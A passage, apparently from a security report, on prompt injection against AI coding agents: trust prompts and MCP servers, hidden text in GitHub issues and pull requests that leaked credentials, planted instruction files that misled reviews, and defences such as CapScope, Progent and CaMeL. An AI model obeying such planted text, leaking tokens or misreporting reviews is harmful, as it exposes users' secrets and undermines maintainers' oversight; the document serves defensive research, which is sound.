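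Utevsky accepts that Anthropic can draw the boundary there, but argues that the user's consent isn't informed. The question in version 2.1.129 asked whether the user had created or trusted the project, and warned that Claude Code would be able to "read, edit, and execute files here". A reasonable person could take this to mean files in that folder, used by an agent they were supervising. The wording did not suggest that a separate program might start immediately and read passwords stored elsewhere on the disk.

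Anthropic's case has some force, because people who trust a project usually go on to run it, and malicious code in its tests could then do the same harm as a malicious MCP server. But some people open a project only to read it or ask questions about it. And when the agent runs a test, the harness can ask for approval or confine the command to a sandbox, both of which an MCP server of this kind avoids.

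Claude Code's history supports Utevsky. Before version 2.1, the trust question warned that the project's MCP configuration could execute code, and the user could trust the folder but leave its servers off. Anthropic removed both the warning and the option. It had earlier accepted that an unclear question could itself be a flaw. Its 2025 advisory on the hooks problem, reproduced in Vulners' *Claude Code Vulnerable to Arbitrary Code Execution Due to Insufficient Startup Warning*, says the warning "did not properly document" what accepting it would allow. The two cases are close but not identical, because the newer question does mention executing files.

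Utevsky also points out that the warnings are inconsistent. If a project's settings would make Claude Code skip its permission prompts, a second warning appears in red with "no" selected. Settings that approve the project's MCP servers get no such warning, although Utevsky considers them more dangerous because the servers start without any decision by the model. Anthropic replied that the two settings affect different parts of the product, and that the red warning is an extra layer of defence on one of them. This explains how the difference arose, but users whose project settings approve MCP servers still see only the milder question.

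Cursor's developers had a similar argument with Manifold in July over a setup command that ran before Cursor asked whether the user trusted the project. They moved the command after the question, then closed the report as informative. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Before Trust Verification*, they argued that the user has to open an attacker's project and that Manifold had not shown a bypass of workspace trust. Manifold answered that the product is meant for copying other people's projects. Manifold seems right on the second point, since a command that runs before the user answers doesn't need to bypass the question.

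Under Utevsky's fairly modest proposals, a project's files couldn't approve the project's own servers, and the harness would ask about each new server by name, with "no" as the default. Gemini CLI already lists the servers, so at least naming them is practical. Nobody in this dispute has measured how many users would refuse if the question were clearer. Someone who opens several unfamiliar projects a day may well press Enter regardless, so a safer default could matter more than better wording.

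More questions don't necessarily cover every way a project can run code either. Codex has not loaded hooks from untrusted projects since version 0.122.0, and it has a separate review for new and changed hooks. But Datadog Security Labs notes that this review covers only a hook's definition, so if the definition runs a script, someone can change the script without triggering another review. Datadog's researchers also got a trusted project to run code in Codex without a hook, by having it define an MCP server, which started without any such review.

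They found another route in Claude Code, where a trusted project's settings could change which program ran when Claude Code called Git. They argue that a reviewer has to find every hiding place because an attacker needs only one. They advise developers to treat trusting a project as equivalent to running its setup script, and to open unfamiliar projects in a disposable environment that holds no passwords. This advice is cautious, but it applies however a vendor words its question about trusting a project.

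### Where hooks can be defined

A company that relies on hooks has to know which ones its programmers' agents will run. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code lists several places where a hook can be defined, and some of them are included in work that programmers get from other people.

| Place | Who normally controls it | Does it travel? |
|---|---|---|
| Managed settings | The company's administrator | No; the company installs them |
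| User settings, in the home folder | The user | No |
| Project settings | Anyone who can change the project | Yes, with every clone |
| Local project settings | The user, for one project | Not normally |
| A plugin | The plugin's author | Yes, with the plugin |
| A skill or subagent file | The file's author | Yes, if it is part of a project or plugin |

Utevsky points out that a malicious project can include its own local settings file, even though Git normally leaves local settings out of what a user shares. That file would take priority over the ordinary project settings, so a rule that blocked dangerous settings only in the project file would achieve very little.

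Plugins carry a different risk because their developers can change them after a user has checked them. The usual precaution is to pin a plugin to one exact version. *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports a flaw in Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI that let the owner of a plugin's repository replace a pinned version with malicious code, without the user clicking on anything. A company that had reviewed a plugin's hooks could therefore have run different ones.

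Administrators can avoid most of these sources by allowing only managed hooks. In Claude Code, the managed setting `allowManagedHooksOnly` blocks hooks from users, projects and plugins, except plugins the administrator has required. A project can't reverse this in its own files because managed settings override all others. This suits a company that needs its screening hook to run on every prompt, because managed settings can also install that hook.

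The rule also blocks programmers' own harmless hooks, such as one that adds the date. An administrator can install the most useful ones centrally, but someone then has to maintain them. A programmer working alone may only need to check a project's settings before opening it and keep personal hooks in the home folder.

Allowing only managed hooks doesn't stop a project from starting an MCP server, and it has no effect on Git's configuration. Utevsky recommends that administrators also use managed settings to turn off automatic approval of a project's servers and list the ones that programmers may use. A programmer working alone can put the same settings on their own computer. These settings would have protected against TrustFall whatever the user answered. GitSpawn needed a fix in the harness, because no Claude Code setting controls what Git reads from a folder.

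## Issues and pull requests as input to automated agents

Many projects on GitHub automatically run an agent when someone opens an issue or a pull request. The agent labels the issue or reviews the proposed change. GitHub Actions, GitHub's automation service, runs these agents through workflows, which are files in the project that list the steps to run after a given event. One step fills in a prompt template and starts the agent on a temporary machine.

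A template for sorting bug reports might contain an instruction for the agent to choose a label, plus blanks for the issue's title and body. When a stranger opens an issue, the workflow copies their text into the blanks and sends the result to the model as a user message, which ranks above a tool result.

No user is present to notice anything odd, and the machine running the agent often holds credentials. The agent needs an API key to use the model and usually a GitHub token, a temporary password that lets it post comments or change the project. If the agent replies in a public thread, the attacker can read the reply.

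*Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (2026) distinguishes two forms of this vulnerability. In one, outside text leads the agent to misuse its own tools. In the other, the agent only writes an answer, but a later script in the workflow acts on it. Taking away the agent's tools therefore doesn't remove the danger if a script uses the agent's output without checking it.

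### Comment and Control

In April 2026, the security researcher Aonan Guan published an attack on three of these agents, found partly with researchers at Johns Hopkins University. The attack's name, Comment and Control, is a pun on "command and control", the channel through which an attacker directs hijacked computers. *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (Guan, 2026) explains that the attack used GitHub itself as the channel. The attacker posted text on GitHub, the agent acted on it, and the stolen credentials appeared there.

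| Agent | Where the attacker's text was | What leaked | Reward to the researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review | Title of a pull request | Anthropic API key and GitHub token | $100 |
| Google's Gemini CLI Action | Title of an issue and comments on it | Gemini API key | $1,337 |
| GitHub's Copilot agent | Hidden text in an issue | Four credentials, including GitHub tokens | $500 |

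The first two agents could start as soon as the text arrived. Copilot started only when a maintainer assigned it the issue, but the maintainer would have seen only an innocent request.

Copilot also had three protections outside the model, and Guan got past all of them. One removed credentials from the commands the agent ran, but other programs on the same machine still held them. Another scanned the agent's changes for secret keys, but recognised them only in their usual form. The third, a firewall, blocked most outside addresses but had to allow GitHub, where the attacker could collect the stolen credentials.

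Anthropic rated the flaw in its tool 9.4 out of 10 for severity. It blocked the command Guan had used and added security advice to the documentation, but said the tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". GitHub first closed the report as a known issue that it could not reproduce. After Guan supplied more evidence, GitHub reopened the report, called the exposure a known design limitation, and said it was exploring tighter restrictions.

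None of the three companies published an advisory or a CVE entry, according to *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* (Lyons, 2026). Guan told Lyons that some users were still pinned to a vulnerable version. Pinning keeps out fixes as well as malicious updates, so these users particularly needed a warning.

Blocking one command was a weak repair because, as Guan pointed out, other commands could achieve the same result. Microsoft's threat researchers found a similar gap in Claude Code Action, Anthropic's general-purpose agent for GitHub. It could keep credentials away from the commands the agent ran, but the agent's file-reading tool lacked that protection and could reach the API key. Anthropic blocked that access in version 2.1.128 of Claude Code. Each repair blocked one way of reaching a credential but left the credential on the machine.

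### How many workflows are exposed

Fendley, Liu and colleagues (2026), including Guan, looked for the flaw on a larger scale in an academic paper also called *Comment and Control*. They collected 112,568 workflows from active GitHub projects and built software to check whether an outsider's text could reach an agent. The software then tried to hijack the agent in a private copy of the project that contained fake secrets, revising its attack after each failure.

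The software found 4,174 workflows that it could hijack, or 3.7% of the total. Many of the collected workflows may not run an agent, so the share among those that do could be much higher. The 4,174 workflows rely on only 15 shared components, including the official ones for Claude Code and Gemini CLI. A fix to one component could protect hundreds of projects if they install it.

Fendley and colleagues detail nine of the affected GitHub projects. Six had a defence in the prompt, and three of those also had restrictions in code. Google's component had both. Its template marked the outsider's words as untrusted, and its harness allowed only a short list of commands, but the attack still leaked a credential. Google has since fixed the flaw.

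Attackers try this outside the laboratory, though rarely. Nakibly and Babo found that more than half of the 43 attacks in their GitHub census targeted a maintainer's own agent for sorting issues, reviewing changes or running automated checks. About one in five included the names of the agent's real tools or output fields, so the attacker had evidently read the workflow. One of them, in July 2026, targeted Google's Gemini CLI project. The issue looked like an ordinary bug report but contained hidden text meant to make the project's duplicate-finding agent expose its GitHub token.

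Some projects have added another weakness by having their agents leave hidden notes for one another in issues and pull requests. Nakibly and Babo found 47 notes, in ten projects, that recorded an approval or a skipped check. Anyone who can comment can write an identical note. GitHub records which account posted each note, so an agent or script that relies on these notes should check the account.

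### GitInject

In *GitInject*, Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026) tested attacks on real workflows instead of simulated ones. Their software creates a temporary GitHub project, submits a malicious issue or pull request, lets the workflow run, inspects the result and then deletes the project. The researchers owned every project and paid for every model call.

Simulators missed most of the attacks that succeeded in real workflows. The researchers compared their GitHub results with those of three simulators on 69 combinations of attack, model and task, 14 of which succeeded on GitHub. AgentDojo, the benchmark used in several of the detector tests, missed 10 of those 14 and predicted success for 8 of the 55 that failed. The other two simulators missed all 14. None of the three was built to reproduce GitHub's machines, where the outcome often depends on details such as which folder holds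 a token.

The main tests covered eleven attacks on agents from four providers. Not every attack applied to every agent, and the table lists an attack as successful if it worked against at least one of the models the researchers tried with that agent.

| Agent | Stole a credential | Misled a review | Revealed private projects | Ran up the owner's bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 1 of 3 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
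| Codex | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | Not tested | 1 of 1 |
| Gemini | 2 of 4 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Cline | 0 of 1 | Not tested | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 |

Codex looks worst here, mainly because of its results with older models. GPT-5.4, the newest model tested with it, resisted all four attacks on credentials and reviews, while all four succeeded against GPT-4o-mini. Claude Opus 4.7 also resisted every attack of those two kinds. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most capable Gemini model tested, did not, so a project can't assume that upgrading the model will solve the problem.

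The attacks that ran up the project owner's model charges were the least serious. A pull request with a very long description cost the owner up to $1.11, and $0.32 even when the model refused. A hundred of them would cost between $32 and $111, which is annoying but unlikely to cause serious financial harm.

How the text reached the agent mattered more than anything else. Excluding the attacks on the bill and those on Cline, text in an issue or pull request succeeded in 4 of 30 pairings of model and attack, while text in an instruction file succeeded in 14 of 18.

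An outsider's pull request can add or change an instruction file such as CLAUDE.md. The workflow copies the proposed version of the project onto its machine, and the harness loads the file as guidance before anyone has accepted the change. The agent then reviews the pull request under rules that its author wrote. In one test, a pull request contained a security flaw and an instruction file that discouraged the agent from reporting it. Two of the three Claude models missed the flaw, but Claude reported it in a comparison run without the file.

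The researchers ran each attack five times, and on GitHub every attack either always worked or always failed against a given model. With so few runs, they calculate that an attack that failed all five times could still have a true success rate as high as 43%. Rewording the attacks made no difference in a smaller test with Claude Sonnet 4.5. All ten paraphrases of each instruction-file attack worked, and all ten of each pull-request attack failed.

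Two of the attacks on Claude also worked through instruction files on GitLab and Hugging Face, which also host code. On Hugging Face, the text of the pull request alone was enough to leak a token in all five runs, but it was never enough on GitHub or GitLab. Isbarov and colleagues suspect that the Hugging Face agent doesn't separate outsiders' text from the operator's, but they did not check this.

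### A developer's agent with the developer's permissions

The same thing can happen when a person starts the agent. *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) reports that hidden text in Azure DevOps, Microsoft's service for managing software projects, can lead a coding agent to access sensitive data with a developer's permissions. When the developer asks the agent to look at a pull request, the agent also fetches text that the developer can't see on the page.

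If an agent has the same access as the developer who runs it, someone who opens a pull request can try to use the agent to reach projects they cannot open themselves. A workflow's token may cover a single project, but a developer at a large company may be able to read dozens. The developer might stop an unusual action if the agent asks first, but reading a file in another of the company's projects may not look unusual.

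### Comparing the remedies

Screening the copied text for injections works only if it recognises the attack, whereas running the agent only for known contributors, removing secrets and limiting the token's permissions apply whatever the text contains. Isbarov and colleagues tested several of these settings on nine attacks that arrive by pull request and on five ordinary review tasks.

| Setting | Ordinary tasks completed (of 5) | Attacks that succeeded (of 9) |
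|---|---|---|
| No defence | 5 | 9 |
| A. Don't leave the GitHub token in the project folder | 5 | 6 |
| B. Restrict the agent's tools | 4 | 5 |
| C. Remove Markdown files before the review | 4 | 3 |
| D. Run only for listed authors | 4 | 0 |
| E. Don't let the agent merge changes | 4 | 9 |
| A, B and C together | 4 | 2 |
| A, B, C and D together | 3 | 0 |

Running the agent only for listed authors blocked all nine attacks, but only because they all came from unlisted authors. This restriction also denies newcomers automated reviews, and a public project may have set up the agent largely to deal with newcomers. GitHub can instead require a maintainer to approve each run for an outside contributor. Newcomers can then get automated reviews, but once the maintainer approves a run, the agent is as exposed as before.

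The check also has to cover whoever wrote the text. Many workflows check who started the agent, but Fendley and colleagues point out that a maintainer may start it on a stranger's text. The maintainer may not see a hidden part of that text, as with Copilot, or the stranger may edit it after the maintainer has read it. A workflow can guard against later edits by giving the agent the exact version that the maintainer approved. To deal with hidden text, it can show the maintainer the raw text or leave out everything written by people outside the project.

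An attacker can't get an agent to leak a credential that isn't on the machine, however persuasive the attacker's text is. GitHub's standard step for copying a project onto the machine leaves an access token in the project folder unless the workflow sets `persist-credentials` to `false`. This setting stopped three of the nine attacks and caused no problems in ordinary use. Isbarov and colleagues recommend it for every project that uses this step, with or without an agent.

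By default, GitHub also withholds a project's secrets from workflows that run on pull requests from forks, the separate copies in which outsiders usually prepare their changes. The agent's own API key is one of those secrets, so a project that wants to review outsiders' changes automatically may choose a different trigger that makes secrets available, as Isbarov and colleagues did to test Gemini. If the job needs a key, the owner can at least use one that works only for the model and has a low spending limit, and keep passwords for publishing or deploying software in a separate job.

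A read-only token limits what an attacker can do with the agent or with a stolen token, but it can still expose private code, and it doesn't make the agent's review reliable. When the agent was prevented from merging changes, all nine attacks still succeeded by the study's measure, because the agent leaked credentials or overlooked flaws. Preventing merges is still worthwhile because a person then has to decide whether to merge, but a maintainer who trusts a misleading review may merge the flawed change anyway.

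An agent that posts its own comments needs write permission. A project can avoid granting it by having the agent produce only an answer, which ordinary code in a separate job then posts. That code should accept only answers in a predefined form, such as one label from a fixed list. Otherwise, an attacker who has influenced the agent could use its answer to influence the second job.

**Screening.** A detector placed between the template and the model would be as weak against adaptive attackers as the detectors described earlier. It would also miss instruction files, the more dangerous route, because they arrive with the copy of the project and not through the template. Some simpler filters don't have to recognise an attack. For example, a workflow can cut off overlong text to limit the bill, or remove all hidden comments.

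Removing Markdown files works the same way, and it stopped more attacks than any other setting that still served outsiders. But it hides legitimate documentation changes from the reviewer, and agents can load guidance from other kinds of file. Isbarov and colleagues note that Gemini CLI reads custom commands from a different format, which they did not test, and that the list of such files grows as providers add features. A more precise remedy would be for the harness to load guidance only from the version of the project that the maintainers have already accepted, and to treat proposed changes to that guidance as text to review.

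## Limits on what the agent may do, in CapScope and Progent

Removing a credential from an automated job protects the credential no matter what an attacker writes. Developers can apply the same idea to every action an agent takes. The agent may read hostile text and even follow it, but the harness blocks any action that the user's task does not need.

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a repository. The harness lets the agent read the project's files, but not change them or run programs that could reach the network. The README contains a planted request to send a settings file to an outside address. If the model follows the request and tries to run a command that would send the file, the harness blocks it. The file stays on the computer whether or not the model follows the request, and the user still gets a summary. The permission has to be narrow, because even a tool that only reads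 web pages can send data out in the addresses it requests.

### How CapScope assigns permissions

Bouras and colleagues built CapScope to enforce limits of this kind in Pi, an open-source coding agent. Coding agents can often access any file or run any command they can name, with all the user's privileges. CapScope instead gives each agent a list of permissions, which the harness stores outside the model's context so that no text can change it. CapScope treats the README, AGENTS.md, the project's skill files, code comments and command output as untrusted.

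In one example, a user asks for a fix to failing login tests. A coordinating agent splits the work between two subagents, a runner that runs the tests and a patcher that edits the code.

1. Before any agent reads the project, a separate model receives the user's request and the names of the project's files, but not their contents. It predicts which files and commands the whole task will need.
2. Ordinary code checks the prediction and freezes it as a ceiling for the task. Here the ceiling covers reading the project, editing the source folder and running two testing commands.
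3. When the coordinator starts a subagent, it requests permissions for it, and the harness grants only those that fall under the ceiling. The runner may read the tests and run one command. The patcher may edit the source folder.
4. Before each tool call, a hook looks for a matching permission in the list of the agent that made the call. If there is none, the harness blocks the call and tells the model why.

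Each permission is a pair (e, φ), where e is a type of effect (read, write or run) and φ is a test of the details. If an agent calls tool t with details a, the call goes ahead only if the agent's list contains a pair for which

effect(t) = e and φ(a) = true

The harness checks whether a file's true location lies inside a permitted folder. It splits a command line into its parts and checks each one, so permission to run the tests does not cover another command joined to the test command.

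Now suppose the test output includes a planted note asking for a change to the key that the program uses to issue login tokens. Anyone who chose that key could forge logins. A list of forbidden actions wouldn't block this change, because editing a source file is normal, and neither would a single policy for the whole task, because it has to let the patcher edit that folder. Under CapScope, the runner reads the note and may try to obey it, but it has no permission to edit files.

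### What CapScope prevented, and what it cost

Bouras and colleagues tested CapScope on five small Python repairs. They planted an instruction in each of the five kinds of text and ran every combination three times. The instructions called for plausible actions that the repair did not need, such as running one of the project's own utilities.

| Limits on the agents | Attacks carried out (of 75) | Repairs completed (of 75) | Mean time |
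|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47 | 72 | 145 seconds |
| A fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 | 70 | 140 seconds |
| One policy written for the task, shared by all agents | 33 | 68 | 194 seconds |
| CapScope | 3 | 68 | 316 seconds |

The injected text led the model, Qwen3.5-Flash, to attempt the planted action in 34 of the 75 CapScope runs. The harness stopped the action in all but three of those runs.

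All three successful attacks came through AGENTS.md. Bouras and colleagues describe two ways an attack can still succeed. A permission may be wider than the subtask needs, such as access to a whole folder instead of one file. Planted text may also influence how the coordinator describes a subtask, and so which permissions the subagent gets. Neither can give an agent permissions beyond the task's ceiling.

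The main drawback was longer run times. Blocked agents often tried again, and the model repeated the attack in 27 of the 34 runs where it attempted one. Five runs reached the 15-minute limit, which raised the mean; the median was 208 seconds. A user who was present could have ended some of these loops. Of the seven failed repairs, only two failed because the ceiling lacked a permission the patcher needed. In two more, the runner worked out the right edit but the patcher never received it, and the other three had passing tests but ran out of time.

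The drop from 33 attacks to three is too large to be luck, but the test used one inexpensive model and attacks that did not adapt to CapScope. The test also left out planted file names, which matter because outsiders can choose them and the model that predicts permissions reads them. CapScope does not control what a permitted command does once it starts. The malicious test files that Zhu and colleagues used would still run if the agent had permission to run the tests, so the agent also needs a sandbox.

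### Progent's rules and who writes them

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar check for agents that handle email, payments and other everyday tools. A Progent policy is a list of rules about tools and the details of each call. For example, a rule might allow Slack messages only to Alice. The harness applies rules that forbid a call before rules that allow one, and blocks any call that no rule allows.

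People write the general rules that apply to every task, such as a ban on sending customer records outside the company. A language model writes the rules specific to each task, using the user's request and the list of available tools. The general rules take priority, so the model cannot override the ban.

The model may also revise its rules as the agent learns more. This is riskier, because the model now reads text that an attacker may have written. Progent therefore checks each revision with a solver, a program that can prove whether one set of rules is stricter than another. If A(P) is the set of tool calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ takes effect automatically only if

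A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

A policy revision needs approval if it would allow any call that the old policy blocked. In tests on AgentDojo, 6% of revisions needed approval.

With GPT-4o, Progent cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agent completed about as many harmless tasks as before. Shi and colleagues obtained the 1.0% figure by approving every policy revision automatically, to imitate a careless user. When a careful person reviewed the policies instead, no attack succeeded.

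The 1.0% is impressive, but it is weak evidence of the solver's effectiveness, because nobody in that test would have refused a dangerous revision even if the solver had flagged it. The protection must have come mostly from the policy-writing model, which rarely proposed the permissions an attacker needed.

### Can an attacker mislead the policy writer?

Shi and colleagues tried three adaptive attacks, including texts that urged the policy writer to allow more, and again approved every revision. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) gives the resulting attack success rate as roughly 0.5% to 4.2%.

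Narisetty and colleagues ran their own test in June 2026, using Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, as both the agent and the policy writer. They took eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo suites and repeated the whole test three times. Their adaptive attack was a single handwritten text aimed at the policy writer.

| Suite | Attack success: no defence | Attack success: Progent | Attack success: Progent, adaptive | Tasks completed under attack: no defence | Tasks completed under attack: Progent |
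|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 47.5% | 20.8% |
| Office work | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 56.3% | 28.5% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 45.2% | 27.1% |

Progent remained effective, but the agent made about 15 times as many model calls per task. In the office suite, Progent halved the number of completed tasks and prevented no attacks, because none had succeeded there without it.

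The adaptive attack may have failed because it was weak. Narisetty and colleagues suggest that rewording the text to influence the policy writer made it less effective against the agent. They did not test attacks that use only permitted actions, which they regard as an open threat. They work for LaunchSafe, which builds such defences, but they disclose these limits.

The attacker in *AutoDojo* revised each text over six rounds and gained nothing against Progent either. These results suggest that permission checks are harder to defeat than text detectors. But Nasr and colleagues allowed up to 800 attempts when they broke the detectors, and neither of these independent tests allowed nearly that many.

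### CaMeL keeps outside text away from the plan

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, goes further by keeping untrusted text away from the model that decides what to do. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with a request to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder:

1. A planning model receives only the user's request. It writes a short program that fetches the email, extracts an address and sends the reminder.
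2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns the address.
3. The harness runs the program and records that the address came from an email. If the address isn't on the user's trusted list, the harness asks the user before sending anything.

Text in the email can't add a step to the program, because the planning model never receives it. The text could still lead the second model to return the wrong address, so the harness tracks where each value came from. Willison's 2023 proposal of the two-model design didn't include this tracking.

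CaMeL's planning model has to write a complete program without reading the material the program will process. This reduces the number of tasks the agent completes, though estimates of the reduction vary. Narisetty and colleagues report that, with OpenAI's o3 model, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a drop of about 20% and five times as many tokens. The drop is probably smaller with stronger models because they plan better.

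CaMeL's guarantee can also fail when several agents work together. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) gave three agents CaMeL's protection and planted an instruction in a database. The first two agents handled the database text as untrusted. The coordinator then included a summary of it in a request to the third agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed private data to an outsider. Sending instructions and data between agents separately prevented this. In a wider test, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent had its own protection, and none when instructions and data were also sent separately. The gap was small in practice, but an attacker who knew about it could target it.

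### When nobody can know the permissions in advance

Suppose a user tells an agent to follow the steps in a support ticket. At the start, the harness can determine only that the agent must read the ticket. The ticket turns out to require changing a configuration file, restarting a test server and messaging the team. A permission limit fixed beforehand would either exclude these actions, causing the task to fail, or allow almost anything.

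Progent can add permissions partway through a task. Once the agent has read the ticket, the policy writer proposes the three new permissions, and the solver flags them for approval. If a stranger has added a fourth step to the ticket that sends the configuration file elsewhere, the solver flags that too. The solver can prove that a policy allows more than before, but it can't determine whether the user would want that, so somebody still has to decide.

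AttriGuard, a defence by He and colleagues, is not meant to handle tasks like this, in which an attacker can edit the list of steps. Limiting the agent is easier when the user names the possible actions. If the request is to email Alice when a page is in English and Bob otherwise, the harness can permit those two recipients and refuse any others.

Benchmarks can hide this problem. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, count only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks as requiring the agent to change its plan partway through. All 60 tasks in their own benchmark require this, and each includes helpful third-party instructions that the agent has to follow. A GPT-4o agent completed 53.3% of these tasks with no defense, 6.7% with Progent, and none with CaMeL.

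Progent's policy writer had to choose among more tools than in AgentDojo, and its mistakes accumulated over long tasks until it had blocked almost everything useful. Progent did better with Gemini 2.5 Pro, completing 25% of tasks, but that was still about half the rate without a defense. CaMeL could not change its program once it had started, and it completed no tasks, so the fact that no attack succeeded against it is little evidence of security. Li and colleagues also told the agents never to ask the user for confirmation, so the results apply to these designs working without human help.

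Ma and colleagues found that attacks on Progent in the AgentDojo tasks succeeded at most 11% of the time, even when users left the choice of action to outside text. This was partly because Progent often granted only tools that read data, a restriction that can also stop the agent from doing the user's work.

The loss is much smaller for predictable work. CapScope completed four fewer repairs than an agent with no limits, since a bug fix nearly always means reading code, editing it and running tests. For the ticket, a team could split the job between two agents. The first, with read-only access, would list the steps, and a person would check the list before the second received permission to carry them out. This takes longer, but the person judges the whole plan at once.

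### Harm that needs no forbidden action

In the repository example, the planted text could contain an instruction to leave a security flaw out of the summary. The agent needs no extra permission to do this, as with the misleading reviews in the tests by Isbarov and colleagues, so limits on tool calls do not prevent it.

An attacker can also misuse an action the task requires. He and colleagues point out that removing tools does not stop an attack that needs only the tools already in use. If a user asks an agent to summarise some messages and publish the result, planted text can influence what the agent publishes. Rules about the details of an action help when the right value is known, as with a recipient's address, but not when several values would be legitimate. Shi and colleagues left out two AgentDojo attacks that steer the agent towards a particular hotel, because even a person could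 not tell that the information was false.

A detector might catch some of these attacks, and for an important decision the user can check the original source.

### Approval requests that people stop reading

All three designs can refer uncertain actions to the user, which works only if the user reads the request. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people who approve many requests tend to stop paying attention to them.

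Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, each tester was asked to approve a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

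The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing user approval with its own auto mode, in which a classifier reviews each action. Even so, with a refusal rate of 5%, a design should not depend on people noticing one bad request among dozens. Shi and colleagues' worst-case assumption that users approve everything looks fairly realistic.

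Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands, and its performance did not decline during long sessions. But a classifier can make mistakes that a fixed permission list would not. In a separate test, auto mode missed 7% of attacks designed to get past it, even after Anthropic had improved it. An outside company made 720 prompt-injection attempts against recent Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. That result reflects the models more than auto mode, since only 0.09% of attempts succeeded without any permission checks.

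Asking users for permission less often may work better than making each request clearer. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They may reject many of those plans for reasons unrelated to security, but they seem to read them. A harness could therefore ask the user to approve all the permissions for a task before the agent starts, and interrupt later only if the agent needs more.
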